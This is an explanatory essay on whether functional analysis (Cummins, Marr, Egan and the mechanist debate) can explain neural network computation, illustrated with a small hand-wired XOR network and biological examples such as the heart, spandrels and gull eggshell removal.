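# Whether functional analysis can explain what neural networks compute from their structure

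## Three meanings of "function" and what a trained network is

Functional analysis explains how a system does something complicated by breaking that capacity into simpler ones and showing how they combine. The philosopher Robert Cummins set out this procedure in 1975. Physiologists reason this way about organs, and cognitive scientists about memory, vision and language. Over the past decade, researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have tried to do the same for artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots. They look inside a trained network for the parts and algorithms that produce its behaviour.

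Functional explanation has long had critics. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, objects to functional accounts of both language and organisms. Neural networks are an unusual test case for this dispute because anyone with access to a network's files can read its entire structure, which no biologist can do for a human brain.

A good part of the dispute turns on the word "function", which has at least three meanings. The heart illustrates all of them.

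A physiologist could tabulate how much blood leaves the heart for each amount that enters at each heart rate. That table is the heart's input-output function, a mapping from inputs to outputs that leaves out what happens in between. A steel pump with the same table would have the same function in this sense. The philosopher Frances Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, studies theories of the mind that use the word this way, and she explicitly distinguishes them from Cummins's functional analysis. Her simplest example is an adder. A physical device computes addition if we can pair its physical states with numbers so that the state for n, followed by the state for m, causes the state for n + m. But a system can fit a formula without computing it. Egan points out that Kepler's laws describe the motion of the planets, but the planets do not compute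 those laws.

A part's causal role is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. By pumping, the heart helps the body deliver oxygen and nutrients to the tissues, and the heart's chambers and valves contribute to its own capacity to pump. A causal role is always relative to a capacity that somebody wants to explain. If the capacity is a doctor's ability to find a leaking valve with a stethoscope, the heart's thumping noise has a causal role too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) adds that a part's contribution to disease or death can be analysed in the same way. Some philosophers like this generality, and others think it strays too far from what biologists mean by "function".

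Purpose is a narrower meaning of "function". A part's purpose is the effect for which it was selected or retained, and it is meant to explain why the part is there. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, so pumping explains why animals with hearts exist today. *Function and Teleology*, a chapter in Sarkar and Plutynski's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Biology*, makes clear that the noise hearts make does not explain this. Likewise, holding up spectacles does not explain why people have noses. The chapter compares the heart to a windscreen wiper, which is on the car because it removes water.

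An organ can have a function in one of the last two senses and lack it in the other. Suppose a heart has a hole in the wall between its chambers and is too weak to keep its owner alive. On Cummins's account it lacks the function of circulating enough blood, but if function means purpose, it has that function and is failing at it. A cardiologist who speaks of malfunction therefore relies on purpose, or on some other standard that causal role does not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Peter Godfrey-Smith, accept both notions, using purpose to explain why a trait is present and causal role to explain what it contributes. Keeping both seems sensible, because an argument that works for one meaning often fails for another.

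Separating these meanings lets us distinguish two questions. The first is whether knowing what a system does explains why it has the parts and connections it has. The second is whether knowing those parts and connections reveals what the system computes.

Neither question has an obvious answer, even for the heart. The introduction to *Nature's Purposes*, an anthology that Allen, Bekoff and Lauder edited in 1998, describes a dispute over whether saying that the heart's function is to pump explains anything or is only a shorthand description. Most contributors think it does explain something, but they disagree about what. Answering yes to one question also doesn't imply a yes to the other. An engineer may know exactly what a competitor's chip does without knowing its layout, or have the full wiring diagram of an unlabelled circuit board without being able to tell what the board is for.

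### Neural networks and where their weights come from

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many smaller ones. Its smallest working part is a unit, which multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. The result is the unit's activation. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

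Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The arrangement of layers, units and connections is the network's architecture. The architecture and the weights (including biases) make up the network's structure, which stays the same while a trained network runs, though the activations change with each input.

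Developers choose the architecture, then use training to find the weights. They begin with small random weights, run the network on examples with known answers, and compute a loss, such as the average squared error. The loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process, often a very large number of times.

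The training examples specify the desired output of the last layer only. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), explains that the layers between input and output are called hidden because the training data contain no desired output for them. How the network uses those layers is a by-product of lowering the loss.

Nobody writes down the algorithm that a trained network ends up with. The developers "design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge", as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) puts it. Yet researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can change any internal value at any moment to see what follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress how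 strange this is and compare the researchers to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe at will. Even so, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the paper that accompanied OpenAI's post, says of neural networks in general that "we still understand very little about how they work".

### A network small enough to read

The textbook chapter contains a network that anyone can follow with a pencil. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), one hidden layer of two units, h1 and h2, and one output, y. Call it network A:

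h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2h2

When both inputs are off, their sum is 0, so h1 is 0. The unit h2 receives −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and y is 0. When only one input is on, the sum is 1, so h1 is 1, h2 receives 0 and outputs 0, and y is 1. The hidden values are the same whether that input is x1 or x2, so they don't show which one was on. When both are on, the sum is 2, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and y is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

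| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. Logicians call this operation "exclusive or", XOR for short.

The network needs its hidden layer because a weighted sum of x1 and x2 alone cannot compute XOR. When x2 turns on, the output has to rise if x1 is off and fall if x1 is on. A weighted sum gives x2 one fixed weight, so it cannot do both. The best such model, measured by squared error, outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

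All three meanings of function apply to this small case. The input-output function of network A is XOR. The causal role of h2 is to stay at 0 until both inputs are on and then cancel the 2 that comes from h1. Without h2, the network would output the number of inputs that are on: 0, 1, 1 and 2. The purpose of h2 is to do this cancelling, because the textbook includes it for that reason. If gradient descent had found the same weights, nobody would have intended h2 to do anything, and it is debatable whether training resembles natural selection closely enough to give it a purpose.

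Goodfellow and colleagues set Network A's weights by hand. They note that gradient descent could in principle reach this solution, but would usually not find one with such clean whole numbers.

A single weight can show how the procedure works. Suppose the weight from h2 to y is −1 instead of −2, and everything else is as above. When both inputs are on, the network now outputs 1 instead of 0, so the average squared error over the four cases is 1/4. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is 1/2, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −1.5, then to −1.75, halving its distance from −2 each time. (In real training, all the weights move at once.) The calculation doesn't use the idea of "exactly one" at any step.

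At the start of that exercise, the network had a weight of −1 and output 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is a correct computation of "at least one is on". These outputs were wrong only because the task was XOR. Egan argues much the same about physical devices, including brains. An account of which physical state follows which gives no basis for calling a device's behavior correct or mistaken until somebody attributes a function to the device.

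### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, held that fully understanding any machine that processes information means understanding it at three levels. Cognitive scientists still use these levels to sort explanations of this kind. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. Marr counted Chomsky's grammar as a theory at this level. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

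His illustration was a cash register. It computes addition because only addition meets all of shoppers' expectations of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into separate piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithm may be the one taught in school, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries. The implementation is wires and transistors, though a child could follow the same algorithm with a pencil.

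At the computational level, network A outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. The reason it should compute this has to come from outside the network. If x1 and x2 are the switches at the bottom and top of a staircase and y is the lamp, the lamp should be off when both switches are off, and flipping either switch should always change it. XOR is the only operation that meets both requirements. Egan finds the same dependence on surroundings in Marr's theory of how the eye detects edges. On that theory, the visual system computes a particular smoothing of the image, which helps an animal see only because, in our world, sharp changes in light tend to mark the boundaries of objects.

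The algorithmic description might be that the network counts the inputs that are on, finds how far the count exceeds one, and subtracts twice that excess from the count. The activation of h1 represents the count, and the activation of h2 represents the excess. Someone else might describe h2 as a detector for "both on" and say that the network subtracts 2 whenever the detector fires. The two descriptions agree at every step on the four permitted inputs, and the weights give no reason to prefer either one.

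It is less clear where the weights belong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place them at the implementation level, together with the chips that carry out the multiplications, and say researchers already know essentially everything about this level. An earlier version of Marr's scheme, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), had four levels, with one for the particular mechanisms that carry out an algorithm and another for the hardware that realises those mechanisms. That division suits networks rather well, because one can run network A on a graphics chip, on a phone or on paper without changing its weights. The weights therefore describe a mechanism that is independent of the hardware. In the three-level scheme they belong to the implementation level, and the hard part is working out the algorithm from the implementation.

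For network A, that took a few lines of arithmetic, and checking the answer took a table with four rows. Each added on-off input doubles the number of rows, so a network with 30 inputs needs more than a billion rows, and one with 300 needs about 2 × 10^90, far more than anyone could fill in.

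## Functional analysis: explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

A network with 300 inputs has too many input combinations to check one by one, so a researcher who wants to explain how it does something has to break that capacity into simpler ones. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gave the classic account of what this kind of analysis explains. He reached it by arguing that his predecessors had tried to explain the wrong thing.

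### What naming a function does not explain

According to Cummins, most earlier philosophers assumed that scientists name a thing's function to explain why the thing is there. They also assumed that its function consists of the effects that help a larger system do something or stay in some condition. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood.

Carl Hempel tried in 1959 to turn this into a deduction. For the heart, his argument is roughly this: the animal is in working order; an animal is in working order only if its blood circulates; a heart would make its blood circulate; so the animal has a heart. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else might be circulating the blood. It would follow if blood circulated only in animals with hearts, but surgeons have kept vertebrates alive with artificial pumps. Ernest Nagel accepted the stronger premise anyway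 and defended it with the example of chlorophyll, which green plants do seem to need for photosynthesis. Cummins replies that the function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, yet he could do without it as long as the right one works.

Even a valid deduction would not help, in his view. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow isn't why the building is that tall. Likewise, a heart's pumping is not what caused the heart to be in the animal's chest. Artefacts are a partial exception. A sundial's upright is there because somebody believed it would cast a useful shadow. Cummins also imagines a stone slab that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used for centuries to tell the time. The slab's function is to tell the time, but that is not why it is there.

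Cummins rejects the reply that natural selection connects what hearts do with why animals have them. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that expels excess water. Marine protozoans have one too, although their problem is losing water, and he thinks the explanation of its presence is almost certainly the same in both. He argues that each organism has the parts its inherited genetic plan specifies, and that mutation changes those plans regardless of what the parts are good for. Selection only weeds out bad plans, so he thinks it can explain why a kind of protozoan survives but not why its members have vacuoles. Anyone who defines function as purpose will resist this step. It is the most disputable one in the paper, because weeding out plans also determines which ones are left for later mutations to modify.

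Cummins accepts that people can infer a system's parts from its functions. A botanist can infer from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll, since the best explanation of photosynthesis mentions chlorophyll. But the chlorophyll explains the photosynthesis, not the other way around. Similarly, if a network of ReLU units computes XOR, we can infer that it has a hidden layer, but not how the layer got there. Cummins concludes that a part's function instead helps to explain the capacity of the system that contains the part.

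### How an analysis works

We can explain some capacities with a general law alone, without mentioning the parts of the thing that has them. For example, an object that weighs less than the water it displaces rises when released under water, because the water pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the displaced water.

Other capacities need analysis. An assembly line can turn out a finished product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in an organised way. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning anything one could write as a flow chart. A worker may also be able to whistle, but his function on the line is whichever of his abilities we mention when we explain how the line makes its product.

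Cummins turns this into a definition. Let s be the system, ψ the thing it is able to do, and A an analytical account of that ability. Relative to A, a part x functions as a φ in s if and only if:

- x is able to φ in s, and
- A explains adequately and appropriately how s is able to ψ, partly by citing x's ability to φ.

For the heart, s is the circulatory system, φ-ing is pumping, and ψ-ing is transporting food, oxygen and waste. Without the account A, the heart still has capacities, but none of them is its function. If an assembly line makes two products, a worker may have one function in making the first and another in making the second.

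The simpler capacities need not belong to parts of the system. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe if he can already do each step. Stirring has a function in the recipe, but the cook as a whole does the stirring, rather than some part of him.

Since one can split up almost any capacity somehow, Cummins offers three measures of how interesting an analysis is: how much less sophisticated the smaller capacities are than the one they explain, how different they are in type, and how complex the program that combines them is. These measures tend to go together, because a wider gap between what the parts and the whole can do takes a more elaborate program to bridge. He thinks computational models are so attractive in psychology because they show how a device that can only store ones and zeros could, given enough organisation, solve logic problems.

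A car assembly line does well on all three. Fitting a windscreen takes far less skill than building a car, painting and welding are very different from each other and from building a whole car, and the order of the tasks matters. A workshop where twenty people each build whole chairs does poorly. It can make twenty chairs a day because each person can make one, but making one chair is the same kind of capacity as making twenty and nearly as hard, and the workers are organised only in the sense that their outputs are added together.

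The capacity to explain in network A is XOR, which means telling whether exactly one input is on. In the analysis, h1 counts the active inputs, h2 detects when both are on, and the output unit subtracts twice h2 from h1. Each of these jobs is simpler than XOR, because a single unit can do it and no single unit can compute XOR. The jobs also differ somewhat in type from XOR, since counting and subtracting are arithmetic and "exactly one" is a logical condition. The program is short, with two parallel steps followed by a third. By Cummins's measures this is a modest explanation, which seems right for three units. The analysis can stop at single units, because a unit's behaviour follows directly from its weights and the ReLU rule.

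The other description of network A, in which h2 measures the excess over one, scores about the same. Cummins's definition allows h2 to function as a measure of excess relative to this account and as a detector relative to the first. The accounts differ only on inputs outside the four permitted ones. With both inputs at 0.75, h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0.5 and y is 0.5, as the excess account predicts. The detector account makes no clear prediction, because neither input is fully on.

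### The heart's noise

The definition may seem to count too many effects as functions, and Cummins himself gives an example. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up a circulatory noise. The heart makes the noise throb, and the noise can change tempo because the heart can beat faster or slower. This account is presumably true and has the form of an analysis, but it would be odd to conclude from it that the heart's function is to throb audibly.

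Cummins replies that this analysis does badly on his three measures. It explains a noisy whole by noisy parts, whose only organisation is that they sound together, so talk of functions is "comparatively strained and pointless". Network A allows a similar analysis. The activations of h1 and h2 add up to 0, 1, 1 and 3 for the four inputs. The network can produce these totals and h2 contributes to them, but saying that h2 functions as a contributor to total activation explains little.

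Cummins adds that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong mainly because everyone assumes the capacity being explained is circulation. The three measures rule out trivial analyses, but a sophisticated account of how a tumour grows could still score highly on all of them. He also admits that they are matters of degree, so they provide no cutoff between real and spurious functions. This need not be a problem for an engineer who wants to know how a network produces a mistake, because the same method applies to both mistakes and successes.

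### Whether an analysis explains before anyone has located the parts

Philosophers known as the new mechanists think that explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it: its parts, their activities and their organisation. They therefore doubt that a box-and-arrow diagram of memory explains much when nobody knows what in the brain corresponds to the boxes. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out. Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations" in his blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. If they are right, psychologists don't have their own kind of explanation, but describe the same mechanisms as neuroscientists in less detail.

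The worry behind this is reasonable, because many different flow charts can produce the same behaviour. Craver argues that if the boxes match no real components, the chart either redescribes the behaviour or shows one way it might come about.

Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, replies that evidence separates the actual account from a merely possible one, and that this evidence need not concern location. Suppose we explain a child's ability to do division by her abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add. We can test for each of these separately, and we may discover that she divides in some other way. We can therefore learn whether the analysis is right, and how detailed it is, without examining her neurons.

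Weiskopf's main examples are computer models of perception and thought. In ALCOVE, a 1992 model of how people sort things into categories, each remembered example has its own node. A new object activates the examples that resemble it, and these activate their categories. "Attentional gates" give some properties, such as colour or shape, more weight than others. The model fits human categorisation data fairly well. Yet he doubts that the stored examples or the gates have particular locations in the brain. Storage is probably spread across large parts of the cortex.

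Some models contain components that could not exist. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, binds features together by making the units that represent them fire at the same time. Its designers synchronised the units with special links of effectively infinite speed, which they acknowledged was incorrect. Weiskopf regards the links as a useful fiction that stands in for whatever synchronises neurons in the brain.

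A mechanist can answer that these are immature sketches and that their real parts will turn up. Weiskopf expects that they will in some cases, but he thinks that in others more detail will only mean more functional detail of the same sort. He also applies Craver's own tests for a real part: it has stable properties, several independent methods detect it, researchers can intervene on it, and it exists under normal conditions. The attentional gates pass these tests, since attention affects judgements of similarity as well as categorisation, experimenters can shift it with rewards or disrupt it with distractions, and it is part of normal thinking.

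ALCOVE's attention gates support his case much better than JIM's infinitely fast links do, because an experimenter can manipulate attention and use ALCOVE to predict what will happen. The links let JIM run but leave open how the brain achieves synchrony, so "sketch" seems a fair word for that part of the model.

Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, agrees with Weiskopf that psychological explanations can have force even when nobody knows the neurological details. Weiskopf (2020), in *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, stresses that psychologists and neuroscientists build their models from different basic concepts and test them by different methods, which makes the models hard to combine. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, agrees with Piccinini and Craver that leaving out structure does not by itself make functional analysis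 a distinct kind of explanation. But functional analysis also describes the structure of a task. Long division, for example, arguably has the same steps whether a child or a calculator carries them out. Rumana argues that if tasks are independent of mechanisms in this way, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation.

Both camps accept that an incorrect functional analysis explains nothing and that finding the parts would add evidence. They disagree about whether a correct analysis explains anything when nobody has found its parts. Weiskopf's view that it does seems stronger. Someone who knows that a child divides by using multiplication can predict which division problems she will get wrong if she never learned her seven times table, and can fix the problem by teaching it to her. That explanation seems complete until someone asks how she multiplies.

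### Egan's function-theoretic explanation

Egan defends function-theoretic explanation, which can contain even less structure. It names a mathematical function that the system computes and the facts about its surroundings that make computing this function useful. Unlike Cummins's analysis, it need not break the capacity into smaller ones. For network A, the explanation would be that the network computes XOR and that a staircase lamp with two switches requires XOR. This would also hold for any other network with the same table wired to the same lamp, but the analysis into counting, detecting and subtracting would be false of a network that used different steps. The two kinds of explanation can be combined, since Egan allows that a functional analysis may include function-theoretic descriptions.

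Her best case against the mechanists concerns eye movements. People can hold their eyes still at an arbitrary angle for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain presumably stores the current position. In a model that Seung proposed in 1996, a network in the brainstem integrates eye velocity to obtain position, adding up incoming pulses that carry the velocity and counting opposite directions as plus and minus. Each position corresponds to a stable pattern of activity across the entire network, and no smaller part of the network represents it.

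The philosopher David Kaplan holds that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the relations between its variables correspond to causal relations among the components. Egan argues that the eye model doesn't meet this requirement because its output corresponds to a state of the whole network, and the network is not a component of itself. Kaplan could relax the requirement to allow states of the whole network, but the requirement would then be only that the brain realise the model somehow, which nobody denies.

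Egan doesn't much mind if mechanists call such models sketches. She agrees that a full explanation of a cognitive capacity also requires the algorithm and the neurons, but denies that the models owe their explanatory force to those missing details. For example, she thinks that learning that the motor system miscalculated the distance to a cup already explains why the hand overshot it. Her argument shows that demanding a separate part for each variable is too strict. It is less effective against mechanists in general, because she grants that the eye network's behaviour results from the interaction of its parts.

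### Treating a trained network as a mechanism

In a trained network no part is hidden, so the question of missing parts gives way to the question of which parts to use.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms. Much work on explaining AI answers narrow questions, such as which features of an input mattered most for one decision. Kästner and Crook instead want to know how the trained system is organised as a whole, because testing cannot cover every input a deployed system might meet. They recommend that researchers, like biologists, break a behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each to a part (localisation), and rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition), with experiments at every stage. Decomposition is close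 to Cummins's analysis, to which the mechanists insist on adding localisation.

Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important regions of the image would pick out the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. These units have a causal role in a failure, which Cummins's definition permits. The case is convenient because individual units have this role.

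Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field is looking for mechanistic explanations, but point out that the obvious parts of a network often don't match any clear functional role. These parts include units, weights and attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. Many researchers now think that networks represent properties of their inputs as directions, which are particular combinations of activity across many units.

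A small addition to network A shows how a role can come apart from a unit. Insert a second hidden layer, with units u and v, between the first hidden layer and the output:

u = ReLU(h1 + h2)

v = ReLU(h1 + 2h2)

y = 4u − 3v

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

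The network still computes XOR, but neither u nor v equals the count or the signal for "both". The new layer does contain both quantities, since the count is 2u − v and the signal is v − u. The signal can also be removed without changing the count. When both inputs are on, lowering u by 1 and v by 2 makes each equal 2. The count stays at 2, the signal drops to 0, and the output becomes 8 − 6 = 2, as in network A without h2.

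Weiskopf's question about brains, whether a spread-out pattern counts as a part, also applies to v − u. He objects that if mechanists accept such patterns as parts, the notion of a mechanism loses much of its content, because location is one of the main guides to where a mechanism begins and ends. The objection has less force for neural networks, because physical location matters little in a network that can run on any chip, and a researcher can change a direction as precisely as a single unit. The analysis into counting, detecting and subtracting still holds with the extra layer, though its steps no longer correspond to single units.

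The formulas for u and v make these directions easy to find. In a large network, researchers have to search for them, and what they find depends on how they search. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, find more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, depending on their settings, and there is no principled way to choose among the results. Williams and colleagues think this is a failure only if one assumes that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells and organs without assuming that only one of these levels is real. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

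They also want behaviour to play a larger part in the search. Careful experiments on unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown can suggest a sketch of the mechanism, in Piccinini and Craver's sense, before anyone examines the network's internals. Using functional analyses this way seems sensible whether or not they are only sketches, since a researcher with no idea of the sub-functions would not know which of countless directions to examine.

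Williams and colleagues allow many decompositions. This fits Cummins's definition, under which a part has a function only relative to an account of some capacity. But the decompositions cannot all be right if they contradict each other. If two of them predict different outputs for the same change to the same network, at least one is wrong, and researchers can make the change and check the output.

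## Explaining a biological structure by its purpose

Analysing network A into counting, detecting and subtracting shows how it computes XOR, but not why it has a unit that detects when both inputs are on. Cummins thought scientists who name functions are not trying to explain why a part is there. But biologists often do explain this by naming a purpose. A biologist asked why fish have gills will probably say that gills are there to take oxygen from the water.

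### From a need to a structure

Explanations by purpose often rest on an argument that Hempel tried to turn into a deduction: an organism needs something, it has a structure that meets the need, and so it has the structure because of the need. Hempel saw that this fails if something else, such as an artificial pump in place of a heart, could have met the same need. Philosophers call these alternatives functional equivalents, and they are common in nature. An octopus has three hearts, while a flatworm has none because its body is thin enough for oxygen to seep in from outside.

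A defender could restrict the claim to present-day vertebrates that no surgeon has altered. Their blood circulates only if they have a heart, so the deduction works. Cummins replies that the restriction doesn't help with parts that have a backup, such as kidneys. The two halves of the brain also duplicate some of each other's mechanisms, so neither copy is necessary under normal conditions, yet scientists can still find out what each one does.

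An organism's need for something also doesn't cause its body to develop it. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but people lack an enzyme required to do so. Sailors on long voyages used to die from vitamin C deficiency, and their need for the enzyme didn't make their bodies produce it.

### How selection repairs the argument

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright defined function without referring to needs. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a result of their being there. Functional equivalents are no longer a problem, because Wright isn't trying to deduce the heart's presence from anything. Similarly, if a woman took the train to work, the train explains how she got there even if a bus would also have worked.

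Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the debate. But the word "because" in Wright's definition lets in odd cases. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas. Before he can mend it, the gas knocks him out. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so the definition would make releasing gas the leak's function.

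Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, ties a thing's function to its history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists partly because they did it. An animal has a heart partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept those ancestors alive long enough to pass on the genes for hearts. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no proper function. Millikan denies that her theory overlaps with Wright's, though many readers see it as an improved version of his. Wright explicitly refused to reduce "because X does Z" to "because things like X did Z in the past", and she doesn't see how the fact that X does Z now could otherwise explain why X is there.

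Defining purpose by history also explains how a part can have a purpose it fails to fulfill. A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. Millikan argues that its history makes it one, not its resemblance to working can openers, since driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. A part doesn't have to succeed most of the time either. A mating display is for attracting a mate even if it usually fails.

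Cummins would object that selection only weeds out bad genetic plans and so cannot explain why anything has the parts it has. A simple model in Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), based on an example from Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander, suggests that Cummins underrated the effect of weeding. In the model, a lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, that must spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. If all the wheels spin at random once per second, the phrase would take about 10^25 years to appear. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, the expected time is about ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right in a fixed order. Random spins produce every letter in both cases, and the only difference is that the second procedure keeps the correct ones. Evolution has no target phrase, as Arthur stresses, but the model shows why keeping what works can be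 a large part of the explanation of how something complicated arose.

A history of selection explains much less about a structure's details. The main artery leaving the heart bends to the left in mammals and to the right in birds. Selection for pumping blood explains why both groups still have a heart and a large artery leading out of it, but not which way the artery bends, since both directions work well.

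### By-products that look designed

Some traits have no purpose, though they appear to. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin began a 1979 paper with the example of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose central dome rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. These spaces are a by-product of resting a dome on round arches, and artists used them for mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

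Gould and Lewontin argued that too many biologists made the visitor's mistake. These biologists assumed that each trait was an adaptation, and when one story about its usefulness failed, they looked for another. But a trait can be a by-product of something else that is useful. Blood, for example, is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, which explains the redness without giving it a use of its own.

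Gould later offered snail shells as a biological spandrel. A shell that coils around an axis can leave a hollow along it, and a few species keep their eggs there. The hollow almost certainly came before this use, because thousands of species have it without keeping eggs in it, and the species that do are late branches of the snail family tree. Someone who looked only at those few species could easily conclude that the hollow evolved as a nursery.

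Adaptationists, who expect that selection shaped most complex traits, have a good reply. Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that the builders of St Mark's could have filled those corners in several ways, so they may well have chosen smooth curved surfaces because these suit mosaics. More generally, a by-product of one choice can be a reason for another. Adaptationists can also point to what their method has achieved. William Harvey reportedly told Robert Boyle that he first thought that blood circulates when he wondered why veins have one-way valves.

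Harvey's question was a good way to find a hypothesis, but he still had to test it. Calling a trait a by-product is also a claim about its history, and it needs evidence just as much. The snail example is convincing because the family tree shows the order of events. Without such evidence, a good fit between a trait and its use doesn't show whether the trait evolved for that use or is a by-product.

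### What a purpose leaves unanswered

Even a correct account of a structure's purpose explains only part of what a biologist wants to know about it. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about anything an animal does: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive or reproduce, and how it evolved.

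Tinbergen's work on black-headed gulls illustrates this kind of explanation. Soon after a chick hatches, a parent carries the empty eggshell away from the nest. Tinbergen's group laid out eggs with and without broken shells beside them, and found that predators took more of the eggs that had shells nearby. Removing the shell therefore helps to hide the brood. Kittiwakes, gulls that nest on cliff ledges few predators can reach, leave the shells where they are, which supports this explanation.

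Knowing this, we still don't know what about a shell prompts the gull to pick it up, or what happens in the bird's brain when it does. We also don't know whether young gulls have to learn what a shell looks like, or what the gulls' ancestors did before they removed shells. The egg experiment could have had the same result under many different answers to these questions. A purpose can only suggest where to look for the mechanism, which Cummins's kind of analysis can help explain.

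### Whether training gives parts of a network a purpose

Animals develop within a lifetime and evolve over many generations. In a neural network, a single process, training, forms the parts of an individual network, as development does in an animal, and may also select them, as evolution does.

Philosophers of AI care about this partly because of teleosemantics, a theory Millikan helped to develop, on which the meaning of an internal state depends on its function. A state in a toad's brain can be about flies because toads with such states caught more flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models, where the function of a configuration of weights would depend on its role in lowering the loss during training. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world even if no human interprets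 them. They are responding to a thought experiment in which a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways and learns to answer their messages from statistical patterns alone, so its replies seem to mean nothing to it. Part of their answer is that training, particularly on people's ratings of a model's responses, can select internal states for carrying information about the world.

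Whether this works depends on how closely training resembles selection. Millikan's basic definition requires copies, and gradient descent doesn't make any, because it repeatedly changes a single set of weights. The philosopher Justin Garson proposes a broader account in which differential retention is enough. In a developing brain, some connections between neurons survive and others disappear, depending on what they do. Garson allows a surviving connection to have a function even though it leaves no descendants, provided it belongs to a population whose members affect each other's chances of survival. Without this condition, the account would give a function to the hardness of rocks on a beach, since hard rocks outlast soft ones. The condition also excludes Boorse's leak. The weights in a network arguably meet it, because they all respond to the same error, and once some of them have reduced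 it, less remains for the others to correct.

In Arthur's account, a system can undergo cumulative selection without being part of a population. It does so if its features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. A single lock with turning wheels can qualify, and Arthur includes neural networks among the examples. The weight from h2 to the output, which moved from −1 to −1.5 and then to −1.75, fits the last two conditions fairly well. Its steps became smaller as it approached −2, so the values that worked better also lasted longer.

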